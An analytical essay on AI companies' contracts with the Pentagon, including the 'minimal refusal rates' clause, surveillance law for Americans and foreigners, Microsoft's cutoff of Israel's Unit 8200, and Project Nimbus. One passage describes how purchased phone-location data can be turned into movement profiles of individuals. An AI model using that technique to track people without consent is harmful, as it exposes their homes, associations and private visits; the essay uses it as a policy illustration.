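Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this close collaboration casts doubt on the limits the companies say they set. The wording on autonomous systems is weak evidence for her view, because such systems are not necessarily weapons, and Anthropic openly offered to help the Pentagon make autonomous weapons more reliable. But the records show that the four companies started from similar agreements, so the differences between them came mainly from later amendments.

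The amendment that put OpenAI's models on classified networks, dated 27 February, confirms part of the company's account. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, which run operations. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. That section might give OpenAI the control it claims or limit that control. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released their classified agreements, which might contain one.

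Another version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, contains the disputed phrase. It lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company must deliver, and defines them as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, a separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed an expanded P00003 on 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal.

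OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to the phrase. Its spokesman said the document was apparently an early Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it. The government has been less consistent. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days afterwards, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one later. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether it was in an earlier one.

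There is some reason to doubt these denials, because The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts and nothing it received was marked as a draft. But the signature page shows only that OpenAI agreed to a document called P00003, and several versions may have had that number. The final text would probably settle the matter. The February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out everything beneath it.

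OpenAI says the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals and that it said no. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, reads the request as asking for "little or no safeguards", but it could have been more modest. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise airstrikes, and a military customer would need a model that refuses less. OpenAI promises not to supply models with their "guardrails off" and not to remove "key" safeguards, but it could keep both promises and still supply a model that seldom refuses.

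### Google's reported terms

Google signed its classified deal on 27 April. *The Information* reported the terms the next day, citing one person familiar with the matter. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify them. The reported contract allows "any lawful government purpose", but describes the system as not meant for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons that lack suitable human oversight and control, and adds that it "should not be used" for either. It reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

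Later reporting confirmed some of this. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the agreement contains the "lawful use" language (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Google confirmed to Bloomberg that it had amended its existing contract to give the Pentagon access through an API, which lets other software use a model (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). But the single anonymous source is still the only evidence for the clauses on vetoes, safety settings and intended use.

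If the report is accurate, Google's limits cover more activities than OpenAI's but bind the Pentagon less. Google's terms mention target selection, which OpenAI's published clauses do not. But "should not" expresses a wish, and the next clause denies Google any say in lawful operations. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that OpenAI's contract seemed to offer some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, while Google's offered none. He also read Google's terms as requiring the company to remove safeguards that block lawful uses. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its agreement and that other terms might undermine its assurances.

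Google says that providing API access to its models on "industry-standard practices and terms" is a responsible approach. It also says it remains committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google may not be able to monitor what the Pentagon asks its models, even though the term "API access" suggests that it could. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) guesses that Google installs the models on servers inside the military's own isolated network, where the company would see nothing. Turner worked on AI safety at Google's main AI laboratory until he resigned over the deal, but he does not claim to know how the company set up the system.

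### Google's abandoned pledge and its staff

Google gave up more of its earlier position than OpenAI or xAI did. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that DeepMind's technology would never be used for military purposes. In 2018, after a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, it published its AI Principles with a list of "applications we will not pursue". The list included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". According to Turner, the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year.

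Google deleted its list of prohibited projects on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and has since argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. He has also told staff that the company's principles have not changed. As Turner objects, this is hard to reconcile with the removal of explicit prohibitions. The old list ruled out certain projects in advance, whereas Google now decides case by case whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms.

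The new process does sometimes stop a project. On 11 February 2026 Google told the government that it was leaving a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that turns spoken commands into instructions for drone swarms. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* cites internal records, seen by Bloomberg, which show that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that xAI competed to build the drone software, while OpenAI took a limited part, translating voice commands but staying out of drone control, weapon integration and target selection.

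Google signed the classified deal less than eleven weeks after leaving the contest. It could argue that building drone software is different from selling a general-purpose model that a customer might use in some weapon. That difference is real, and arms-control rules often depend on a similar one. But ethics reviewers have to know what a project is for, and they can learn almost nothing about that from a contract for any lawful purpose. Turner's objection on this point is strong, because the contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for work that Google might have turned down if the Pentagon had proposed it separately.

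Google employees had been campaigning against such a deal since February. About 250 people in its research divisions signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter in support of Anthropic. On 27 April, more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They wrote that otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg.

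One researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, compared with about 4,000 on the petition against Project Maven. Google still told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Former employees told Nolan that layoffs and tighter controls on internal discussion had weakened the staff since the Maven petition. In 2026 Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms and that Anthropic's refusal had got it blacklisted.

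The letter demanded much broader restrictions than Anthropic's two limits, since it would also have ruled out translation and logistics on classified networks. The signatories wanted this because Google could not check what happened there. Turner signed although he disagreed with where the letter drew the line. He had drafted a 25-page alternative with binding limits and an internal review body. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, but Turner never heard what they thought of it.

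A few people resigned, including Turner and a director of Android security. In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, left over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public. Protest had more effect at OpenAI. According to Tillipman, the open letter and a customer boycott drove the March amendment. Altman admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI's staff and customers could object to particular clauses because the company had published them.

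### xAI's unpublished terms

xAI's agreement came first of the three. A Pentagon official confirmed it to Axios, in *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), on 23 February, when Anthropic was still the only supplier of models on the most sensitive networks. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. It has not published any of the contract, and no leak has revealed a limit on surveillance or weapons.

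xAI may still have agreed to some limits. The federal records are incomplete, and Warren asked Hegseth how xAI's February terms differed from those he announced in May. Altman told OpenAI's staff that a competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", but he was defending his own deal.

xAI also had the least to give up. Its public usage policy does not mention conventional weapons or state surveillance, so a lawful-use contract conflicts with it much less than with Google's old principles or OpenAI's red lines. By the test of whether a company applies its stated rules to everyone, xAI may do better than either, but only because its rules ask so little.

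### How the type of contract affects enforcement

A supplier's ability to enforce even a clear limit depends on the type of contract. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses and a procedure for disputes. A contractor who thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and seek compensation later. The government can order changes or end the contract whenever it chooses. Under these rules, a company that objected to a surveillance project might win money long after the surveillance had taken place.

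The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract that falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation and is often used for prototypes. The standard disputes law does not apply to these agreements, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. A company with a strong bargaining position might secure a right to suspend service immediately. A company that negotiates in a hurry may get less protection than the standard rules would have given it.

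Anthropic's 2025 award was an other transaction. Tillipman noted in March that OpenAI had not disclosed which type of agreement it had signed. According to records released since then, OpenAI's classified deal expanded its 2025 prototype agreement. Google also amended an existing contract, so both deals are probably other transactions. If so, the remedies under them depend on clauses that nobody outside the parties has seen.

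Many models also reach the armed forces through another company's product. For example, the military uses Claude through a targeting platform made by Palantir, a defence software company. The developer then has to include its limits in its contract with the intermediary as well, and its own agreement with the Pentagon may not govern how the armed forces use the model in the field.

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But termination would come after the breach and would end every legitimate use of the model too. It also may not be possible. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep using it until a replacement was ready.

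### Layered safeguards or written bans

These weaknesses are the best argument for OpenAI's approach. OpenAI accuses other laboratories of weakening their safeguards for national security customers. It argues that cloud deployment, classifiers and cleared staff, on top of a contract and existing law, protect its red lines better than a written ban alone. Anthropic's lawsuit supports the point about written bans, since Anthropic could not have stopped a breach of its two limits and might never have known of one. If OpenAI has the control it describes, it might detect a violation that Anthropic would have missed.

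But a safeguard needs a rule to enforce. A classifier can block requests to fly a drone, but it will have difficulty distinguishing location records obtained with a warrant from those bought from a data broker, or determining whether the people in them are Americans. Someone has to decide which of those cases to block, and if the contract permits every lawful use, the Pentagon can say that OpenAI has no right to block any of them. Safeguards also fail. Transformer cites a 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose researchers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested.

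OpenAI's argument therefore best supports having both safeguards and a firm contractual right to back them. Under Google's reported terms, which lack such a right, the customer can ask Google to change its safeguards. The government may want such powers more widely. According to Tillipman, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would forbid AI systems to refuse requests on the basis of a supplier's "discretionary policies". Under such a clause, OpenAI would breach its contract if it used its discretion over safeguards to block requests.

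The Pentagon can also avoid a supplier's limits more simply, by using a different model. OpenAI asked it to offer the same terms to every laboratory, but a customer with several suppliers can give each task to whichever model will do it. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform on 31 August. If OpenAI's safeguards block a lawful request that xAI's model accepts, OpenAI stays out of the operation, but the operation can still go ahead. To limit what the Pentagon may do with AI, these contracts would have to bind either all its suppliers or the Pentagon itself, and they do neither.

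## Whom the ban on domestic surveillance protects

The surveillance limits in the Pentagon dispute protect Americans. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, and OpenAI's amended contract protects "U.S. persons and nationals". Neither company is known to have sought similar protection for foreigners abroad. The distinction follows US surveillance law, which gives foreigners abroad few rights against American intelligence agencies. But the companies' general usage policies do not distinguish by nationality, so a private customer may have to respect a German's privacy in ways the Pentagon does not.

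### Americans and foreigners in US surveillance law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a judge's warrant to read someone's messages or listen to their calls. It protects Americans and, in general, foreigners living in the United States. People abroad do not have the same protection. Irion, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, wrote in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (2026) that the Constitution does not limit surveillance of international communications, and that two other legal instruments expressly authorise it.

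One of these is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets intelligence agencies require US phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of non-US persons believed to be outside the country. A special court approves certifications once a year that set the scope of the collection, but no judge approves each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), which summarises official reports, gives the government's estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect whatever Americans write to those targets, and can search it for a particular American's messages without a warrant. The FBI reported 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022.

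Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, and Congress had not renewed it by early December. The lapse has had little effect so far because the court approved a one-year certification in March, and the law allows collection to continue until that expires, probably on 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over data until then, as McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

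The intelligence chiefs want Congress to restore the law, possibly through the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress meets. Other members, led by Senator Ron Wyden, are holding out for reforms such as a warrant requirement. The warrant requirement civil liberties groups want would apply only to searches for Americans' communications, so it would not protect a German whose emails the agencies had collected.

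The other instrument is Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that covers much of the spying that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not, including interception abroad. Agencies do not need Congress to authorise each programme under it. Like Section 702, the order restricts collection against Americans, but under different rules.

Agencies can also buy personal data without a warrant, and Anthropic's limit on surveillance responds to this gap in the law. Intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns, according to Amodei. Civil liberties groups call the gap the data broker loophole and asked Congress in November to close it. The difference between Americans' and foreigners' legal protections is much smaller for purchased data than for phone calls or emails. A contract that forbids the Pentagon to track Americans with purchased data therefore protects them where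 the law does little, but it adds no protection for foreigners.

### Nationality, territory and "a person"

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules define the protected group in three ways. OpenAI's Pentagon contract defines it by legal status, as US persons and nationals, which leaves out a foreign student in Texas on a temporary visa. The company's principles for national security work also use territory, so they protect the student, but only against mass surveillance. In July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) stated that the principles also apply to the company's existing work with the Pentagon. It did not explain how OpenAI would enforce a principle that goes further than the contract, which allows all lawful purposes.

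The general usage policies are the broadest of the three, at least in their wording. Anthropic's policy protects "a person" against tracking without consent, and OpenAI's privacy rules begin "People are entitled to privacy." Neither policy requires the customer to find out anyone's nationality. The narrower definitions apply only when the customer is a government.

### An example with purchased location data

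Suppose a customer wants software that reconstructs people's movements. Many phone apps record where their users are, and brokers buy and resell the records. A typical record contains the phone's identifying number, its coordinates and the time. The software groups the records by phone, joins the points into routes and finds where each phone stops. The place where a phone spends most nights is probably its owner's home, and a home address is often enough to find a name. Regular stops at a clinic, a mosque or a party office reveal much more about the owner, and two phones that repeatedly stop together suggest that their owners know each other. A language model could write this software, or read its output and draft a profile of each person.

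If the customer is a private firm, both companies forbid the project wherever the phone owners live. Anthropic bans tracking through "analysis of previously collected data", which fits records bought from a broker, and also bans building surveillance tools for such uses. OpenAI forbids customers from aggregating, monitoring or profiling people's private information without their authorisation. The firm could still use Claude to count visitors to a shopping street, since Anthropic allows aggregated or anonymised analysis. The firm might also argue that the phone owners consented when they accepted an app's terms. Anthropic permits tracking that people "have agreed to", but does not specify whether a clause in those terms is enough.

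A Pentagon project that deliberately tracked Americans using purchased data would breach OpenAI's contract, because the March amendment explicitly mentions such data. The digital rights group EFF has criticised the amendment's opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", which matters here because buying the data may well be lawful. Anthropic's military terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, a ban that would cover software that profiled a whole city but perhaps not software that followed ten named suspects. Google's reported contract only advises against domestic mass surveillance, and xAI has published nothing that shows whether it would allow such a project.

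If the Pentagon used the software on Germans, for example to find people who repeatedly linger near an American base in Germany, the amendment to OpenAI's contract would not protect them unless they were also US persons. Under the original text, the Pentagon must comply with surveillance law, Executive Order 12333 and directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose" when it handles private information for intelligence activities. Protecting a base would probably qualify. Anthropic's two limits would not have prohibited the project either.

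Whether OpenAI's contract covers the project may depend on which part of US law the unit works under. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), an OpenAI researcher posted that the company's head of national security partnerships had told him the contract excludes intelligence agencies' work under Title 50. Title 50 generally governs covert intelligence gathering, including most of what the CIA and the National Security Agency do and some of the Defense Intelligence Agency's work. If this account is right, an intelligence agency would need a new agreement for the project, while a military unit supporting operations might not. A German whose phone was in the data could not find out which rule applied.

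Germans would get some protection from a different part of OpenAI's principles. The rule on high-stakes decisions is not limited to a government's own population, and its examples include an automated finding that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance or arrest. Under that rule, the software could list suspicious phones but could not decide by itself whom to put under surveillance.

The location records also make a rule based on nationality hard to follow. They identify phones but don't show the owners' nationality, and a file covering the area around an American base in Germany would include soldiers, their families and American tourists. The Pentagon could remove the phones it knew belonged to Americans, but to find the rest it might first have to work out who owned each remaining phone.

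A German agency that wanted to track Germans would need OpenAI's approval, and the company's principles would forbid mass domestic surveillance in Germany as they do in the United States. But OpenAI describes the forbidden activity as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, and a programme with a basis in German law and some internal controls might be neither unauthorized nor unconstrained. Anthropic's general policy forbids the tracking, though the company could relax it under a clause for "certain governmental customers" that is not limited to American agencies. OpenAI lists Germany as a partner in its trusted access programme for cyber defence, but that access does not imply permission to track people. Neither company has published a contract with a German police or intelligence agency, so no public text settles whether the agency could do this.

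### The meaning of "mass surveillance"

Both companies' red lines also depend on the term "mass surveillance", which US law does not define. Wittes (2026), the editor of the legal website Lawfare, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but argued in *The Situation* that the company's limit on mass surveillance was unclear. The Pentagon may legally film everyone who approaches its doors and compare their faces with pictures of known terrorists, but intercepting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants would be "wildly illegal". Both could count as mass surveillance, and so might a database of vaccinations or a map of where Americans live in an area the military is considering bombing.

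Existing law offers no easy substitute. A ban on unlawful surveillance would add nothing to the Pentagon's own standard of lawful use. Wittes considered letting Claude take part in surveillance of communications only where Congress had authorised it, which would allow work under Section 702 and rule out work under Executive Order 12333. He rejected this because 12333 also restricts collection against Americans, and because collecting satellite images, bank transactions and medical records can be just as intrusive as monitoring communications.

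He proposed that Anthropic instead ban the covert acquisition of any type of bulk data on Americans and leave the government free to analyse what it already holds. This rule would be clearer, and in some respects stricter, but it would allow much of what worried Amodei. In the location example, the Pentagon could buy the data without Claude's help and then ask Claude to reconstruct everyone's movements. A useful definition would have to cover analysis, even if that makes it harder to exempt public health research.

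OpenAI's amendment and the general usage policies name activities, such as tracking and monitoring, which partly avoids the question of how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass." But a better definition of "mass" would make no difference to people outside the United States as long as the ban applied only to domestic surveillance.

### The dispute over a double standard

European critics object to the word "domestic". Irion pointed out that the companies had debated only whether the military should use their AI for mass surveillance at home, not whether it should do so at all. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* accuses companies with customers worldwide of treating non-American users as "acceptable collateral". OpenAI is especially open to this charge because it writes in its principles that its "duty is to all of humanity".

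The companies' best defence is that a government has far more power over the people it governs than over people in other countries. It can arrest and prosecute the people it governs and take away their benefits, and it has a motive to watch the journalists and opponents who might remove it from office. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it warns that mass domestic surveillance can undermine the relationship between a government and its people "on which democratic accountability depends".

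Defenders also regard foreign intelligence as a normal and lawful task of a democracy. OpenAI notes that states generally accept the need for it, under appropriate limits, and Amodei supports using it to defend democracies against autocratic adversaries. American officials stress how much they rely on it, and by the government's count, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on information collected under Section 702. A company that refused all surveillance of foreigners would also have to refuse work against hostile armies and terrorist groups.

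The critics can reply that states also use force abroad. An army usually cannot arrest someone in another country, but it can kill them, and a record of their movements helps it find them. The person being watched also cannot vote against the officials who ordered the surveillance. The defence based on state power is therefore convincing for the baker in Munich but much less so for someone living where American forces are fighting. Irion gives the example of the Israeli military, which used Microsoft's cloud to store and analyse millions of Palestinians' phone calls.

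Foreign surveillance can damage democracy too. A government that knew which German politicians were visiting a clinic or a lover could put pressure on them without any legal authority in Germany. Amodei objects to domestic surveillance out of concern for both democracy and privacy, and the privacy concern applies to Germans as much as to Americans. To justify protecting only Americans, Anthropic has to rely on the concern for democracy, or on the claim that foreign intelligence is valuable enough to outweigh the loss of privacy.

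OpenAI's principles are more even-handed than its contract with the Pentagon because they apply the same rule to every government. But a German agency could use OpenAI's models to study people in Ohio while the Pentagon used them to study people in Bavaria, and neither project would count as domestic surveillance. If the two governments then exchanged results, each would have information on its own population that it could not have produced itself. OpenAI might object, since it also refuses to help governments evade legal limits and oversight, but it does not discuss such exchanges.

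Europeans have little influence over any of these rules. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe’s AI Blind Spot* argues that they are more exposed than Americans because their political systems have hardly taken part in the debate about AI in conflict, while Washington promotes American AI to its allies. An agreement between the EU and the United States allows personal data to be transferred to American companies. Irion questions how much protection the agreement's underlying safeguards, which date from the Biden administration, still provide. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) also says these transfers depend on a weakening assumption about the rule of law.

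Irion wants binding international rules on AI surveillance, and wants the EU to demand that its citizens' data get the same safeguards as Americans' data. She opposes leaving the matter to agreements with AI companies because she expects those agreements to repeat the American distinction between citizens and foreigners. That fairly describes the Pentagon contracts, but companies do not have to write their rules this way. Microsoft says it refuses to support mass surveillance of civilians in any country. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt a similar rule, though they would have to define "mass surveillance" and might have to turn down some of the foreign intelligence work they now support.

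## Microsoft, Google and Amazon as suppliers to Israel's military

Microsoft prohibits mass surveillance of civilians of any nationality. In September 2025 it enforced this rule against the military of a close American ally, cutting off some services to Israel's Ministry of Defence after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was storing millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Google and Amazon sell cloud services to the same government under a contract that reportedly forbids them to cut off services in this way.

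### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published an investigation of the unit, conducted with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

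According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to record nearly everyone, because people who carried out stabbings and car attacks were often previously unknown to the security services. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate, customised area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit could then store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Israeli sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

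By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft, and the leaked documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

Three intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". Other sources said that it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. They may well be right, but Microsoft's rule has no stated exception for mass surveillance that prevents attacks.

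Microsoft replied that it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity and had never known of any surveillance of civilians. It said Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. An intelligence source thought staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed the purpose, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. The Israeli army said it operates within international law. After publication, it denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found a few weeks later.

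### What Microsoft found without reading the data

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. Microsoft (2025) responded in May with the results of a first investigation. It said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

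That explanation did not cover the August investigation, which concerned Microsoft's own cloud. On 15 August the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Microsoft and the lawyers examined the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to access their content in this type of investigation.

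Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled "specified" subscriptions and certain cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not list them or name the unit that had lost access. Microsoft declined to answer when the Associated Press asked whether it was Unit 8200, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

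Bills and emails can show that a customer stores an enormous amount of data and runs AI on it, but may not show whose voices are in the recordings. Microsoft partly addressed this problem by giving the ministry a chance to demonstrate that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Microsoft has not published the ministry's answer, if there was one.

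The second review found evidence that the first had missed, although both drew on Microsoft's own documents. The main difference seems to be that, the second time, investigators knew what to look for from the Guardian's allegations. Microsoft called these allegations "additional and precise", and Smith thanked the newspaper for reporting based partly on sources with information that Microsoft could not access. Microsoft did not listen to the recordings because of its privacy commitments, but those commitments do not explain why its first review missed the evidence in its business records.

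### "Every country around the world"

Smith wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and has applied this principle "in every country around the world" for more than two decades. He gave no earlier example of the company cutting off a government. Berger (2025) noted in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that some reporters called the decision the first time a major American technology company had openly imposed sanctions on Israel.

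The sanctions had little effect on the surveillance. Israeli military officials said the unit had expected the decision, had backed up its data and had suffered no damage to its operational capabilities. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to move the archive to Amazon's cloud. The military also kept hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them. Hossam Nasr, one of more than a dozen employees fired or arrested after protests, called the decision "unprecedented" but complained that most of the contract remained intact.

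Microsoft did not break its own rule by keeping the rest of the contract, because the rule forbids a use rather than a customer, and protecting Israeli networks from hackers is a different use. The AI translation that Microsoft still sells the ministry is harder to separate from surveillance. The Associated Press had described translation as a step in processing intercepted calls and messages before the military compared them with its targeting systems. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) reports that the organization and other rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies. Such a suspension would go well beyond the surveillance rule, though perhaps not beyond Microsoft's broader promises on human rights.

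Microsoft's claim to worldwide consistency also covers the United States and China, though its work in China raises separate questions. In February 2026 the Guardian and its partners reported on leaked files about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. The files show that ICE's data on Microsoft's servers grew from 400 terabytes in July 2025 to almost 1,400 in January 2026, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Azure data usage by ICE triples*. ICE was also using Microsoft tools that can detect faces, words and objects in video.

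When the Guardian asked whether the rule applied to American agencies, a spokesperson said Microsoft's approach was "consistent globally" and that the company did not believe ICE was engaged in mass surveillance of civilians. There is some reason to treat this case differently from Unit 8200's, because the ICE files do not specify what the data is, whereas intelligence officers had described the Palestinian archive in detail. A large volume of data could include case files, ordinary email and a lot of video.

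But Microsoft's belief is weak evidence. In August 2025 it was equally unaware of surveillance by Unit 8200, and it found evidence of it within weeks of investigating. There are also grounds for looking more closely at ICE. The University of Michigan Ford School's *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026) describes how the agency gathers sensitive data from private companies and other government bodies, including people's real-time movements, biometrics and online behaviour. Whether this is "mass surveillance" depends on the definition, and Microsoft gave none in its statements on either case. An opinion article, Common Dreams' *No government AI spying*, dismissed the company's answer as "a terms-of-service claim and a profession of ignorance".

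Microsoft's descriptions of its contracts with ICE have also shifted. In December 2025 it reportedly said it had no current contracts that "support immigration enforcement". A month later it confirmed that it had contracts with ICE and its parent department, but said it had no AI services contracts "tied specifically to enforcement activities". Both statements could be true, because an agency can use general-purpose cloud services for enforcement even if the contract doesn't mention enforcement.

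In its statement on ICE, reproduced in Reuters' *Microsoft says it does not 'think' US ICE uses firm's tech* (2026), Microsoft called on Congress, the executive branch and the courts to draw "clear legal lines" on how law enforcement may use new technologies. It did not wait for Israel's parliament or courts to draw such lines before cutting off the Defence Ministry. A company can reasonably want better laws while enforcing its own rule, and Microsoft did repeat the rule. However, it has not mentioned an investigation comparable to Covington's in its statements on ICE. So far, the public record shows that Microsoft has enforced its rule against one foreign military and expressed confidence in an American agency.

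### The outcome of Microsoft's review

Microsoft closed the review in June 2026. In its final summary, the company confirmed that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September and added few facts about what the ministry had done. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) covered the summary on 5 June. The ministry remains a customer, and Microsoft still calls the arrangement a standard commercial relationship.

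Most of the summary concerns future contracts. Microsoft is strengthening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts, and it will review its policies when a project changes or a conflict breaks out. Employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously through a new channel. The company is also reconsidering how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. An employee who learns a government's secrets through such a clearance may not be allowed to tell Microsoft's headquarters about them. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reported that the measures apply to security agencies around the world.

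Microsoft seems to have decided that part of the problem lay in its Israeli office. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*, citing the business daily Globes, reports that the head of Microsoft Israel is leaving after an internal review of the office's defence work, and that the French office has taken charge in the meantime.

These changes could make enforcement more even, particularly the checks before signing, when Microsoft can ask a customer about its plans without opening anyone's files and refuse to sell if the answers are poor. But Microsoft has not published the questions it will ask or the answers that would lead it to refuse, so outsiders can't tell whether it asks ICE and Israel's army the same questions.

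### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply Israel's government and military with cloud computing and AI for an initial seven years. In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published details from leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. According to *No restrictions and a secret wink*, The Wire's republication of the investigation, the contract bars the companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service. A company that suspended service would face legal action and heavy financial penalties, even if it had changed its own policies first.

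According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Nimbus therefore works much like the "any lawful use" clauses in the Pentagon's contracts, with Israeli law as the limit. Israeli officials wanted these terms because they feared that a foreign court, or pressure from employees and shareholders, might make a company cut them off. Any government that moves essential records to a foreign company's servers has reason to worry about this, but the terms apply equally to tax records and to a secret archive of intercepted calls.

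The leaked contract also requires a company to send Israel a small payment if a foreign court orders it to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The amount identifies the country by its telephone code followed by zeros, so 1,000 shekels means the United States (+1) and 3,900 means Italy (+39). If identifying the country would break the order, the company must pay 100,000 shekels instead. Lawyers told the Guardian that such signals might violate American law. The provision could also weaken an outside check on misuse, since prosecutors can obtain evidence that a cloud supplier has promised not to look at.

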